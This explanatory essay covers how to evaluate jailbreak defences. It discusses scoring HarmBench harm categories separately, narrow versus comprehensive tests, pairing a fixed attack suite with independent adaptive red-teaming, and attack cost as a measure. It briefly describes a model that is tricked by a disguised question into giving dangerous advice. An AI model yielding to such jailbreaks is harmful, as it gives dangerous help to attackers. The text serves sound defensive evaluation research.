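Schwinn and colleagues argue that standardising a vague test isn't enough. Jailbreak benchmark scores depend on both what the developer wanted the model to refuse and how well those refusals withstand attack. Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring types of harm separately and studying smaller problems with clear success criteria.

A quarter of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours concern copyright. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of the other 300, but one developer never trained its model to refuse copyright requests. If that model fails on 80 of the 100 copyright behaviours and the other fails on 10, their overall attack success rates are 27.5% and 10%. Scoring copyright separately shows that the models are equally robust on the other harms and that the gap comes from a difference in copyright policy.

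We may learn less from a simpler target about the harms people care about most. For example, a defence could reliably stop a model from revealing a password but still let it give dangerous advice in response to a disguised question. Schwinn and colleagues accept that comprehensive assessments are also needed. Narrow tests seem most useful for finding out whether a training method works at all, because the evaluator can be more certain about each success and failure.

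### A fixed suite and a separate adaptive test

Researchers can use both approaches by comparing methods on a fixed suite and testing claims of security separately. For the comparison, they would evaluate every method with the same behaviours, attack code, budgets, judge and over-refusal test. This would support a claim such as "method A resists these attacks better than method B", but it wouldn't show that A is secure.

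In the second part, a team that knows how the defence works would try to break it and change its attacks as it learns. The results would depend partly on the team's skill, so they would be less suitable for ranking defences that perform similarly. Giving the same team equal time and compute for each defence would help, as would finalising every defence before testing starts. Ideally the team would be independent of the developers, who may search less hard for weaknesses in their own method.

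If an adaptive test finds one verified, repeatable attack, that disproves the claim that a defence withstands attackers with the testers' level of access and effort. Failing to find one shows only that these testers didn't succeed with the resources they had, so the report has to describe their effort in detail.

The cost of a successful attack can be a more useful measure than ASR, especially when every defence eventually fails. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This figure is an upper limit on the true cost, because someone else may find a cheaper method. It also reflects the deployed model and all its safeguards together, so it can't isolate the effect of a training method.

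The two-part design takes more work, and not every paper needs both parts. A fixed suite is enough to compare defences under named attacks, but the adaptive test is needed to claim that a defence withstands determined attackers. Evaluators could add successful adaptive attacks to the next version of the suite, provided they also adapt them to the other defences. Otherwise, the suite would penalise whichever defence they had studied most closely.
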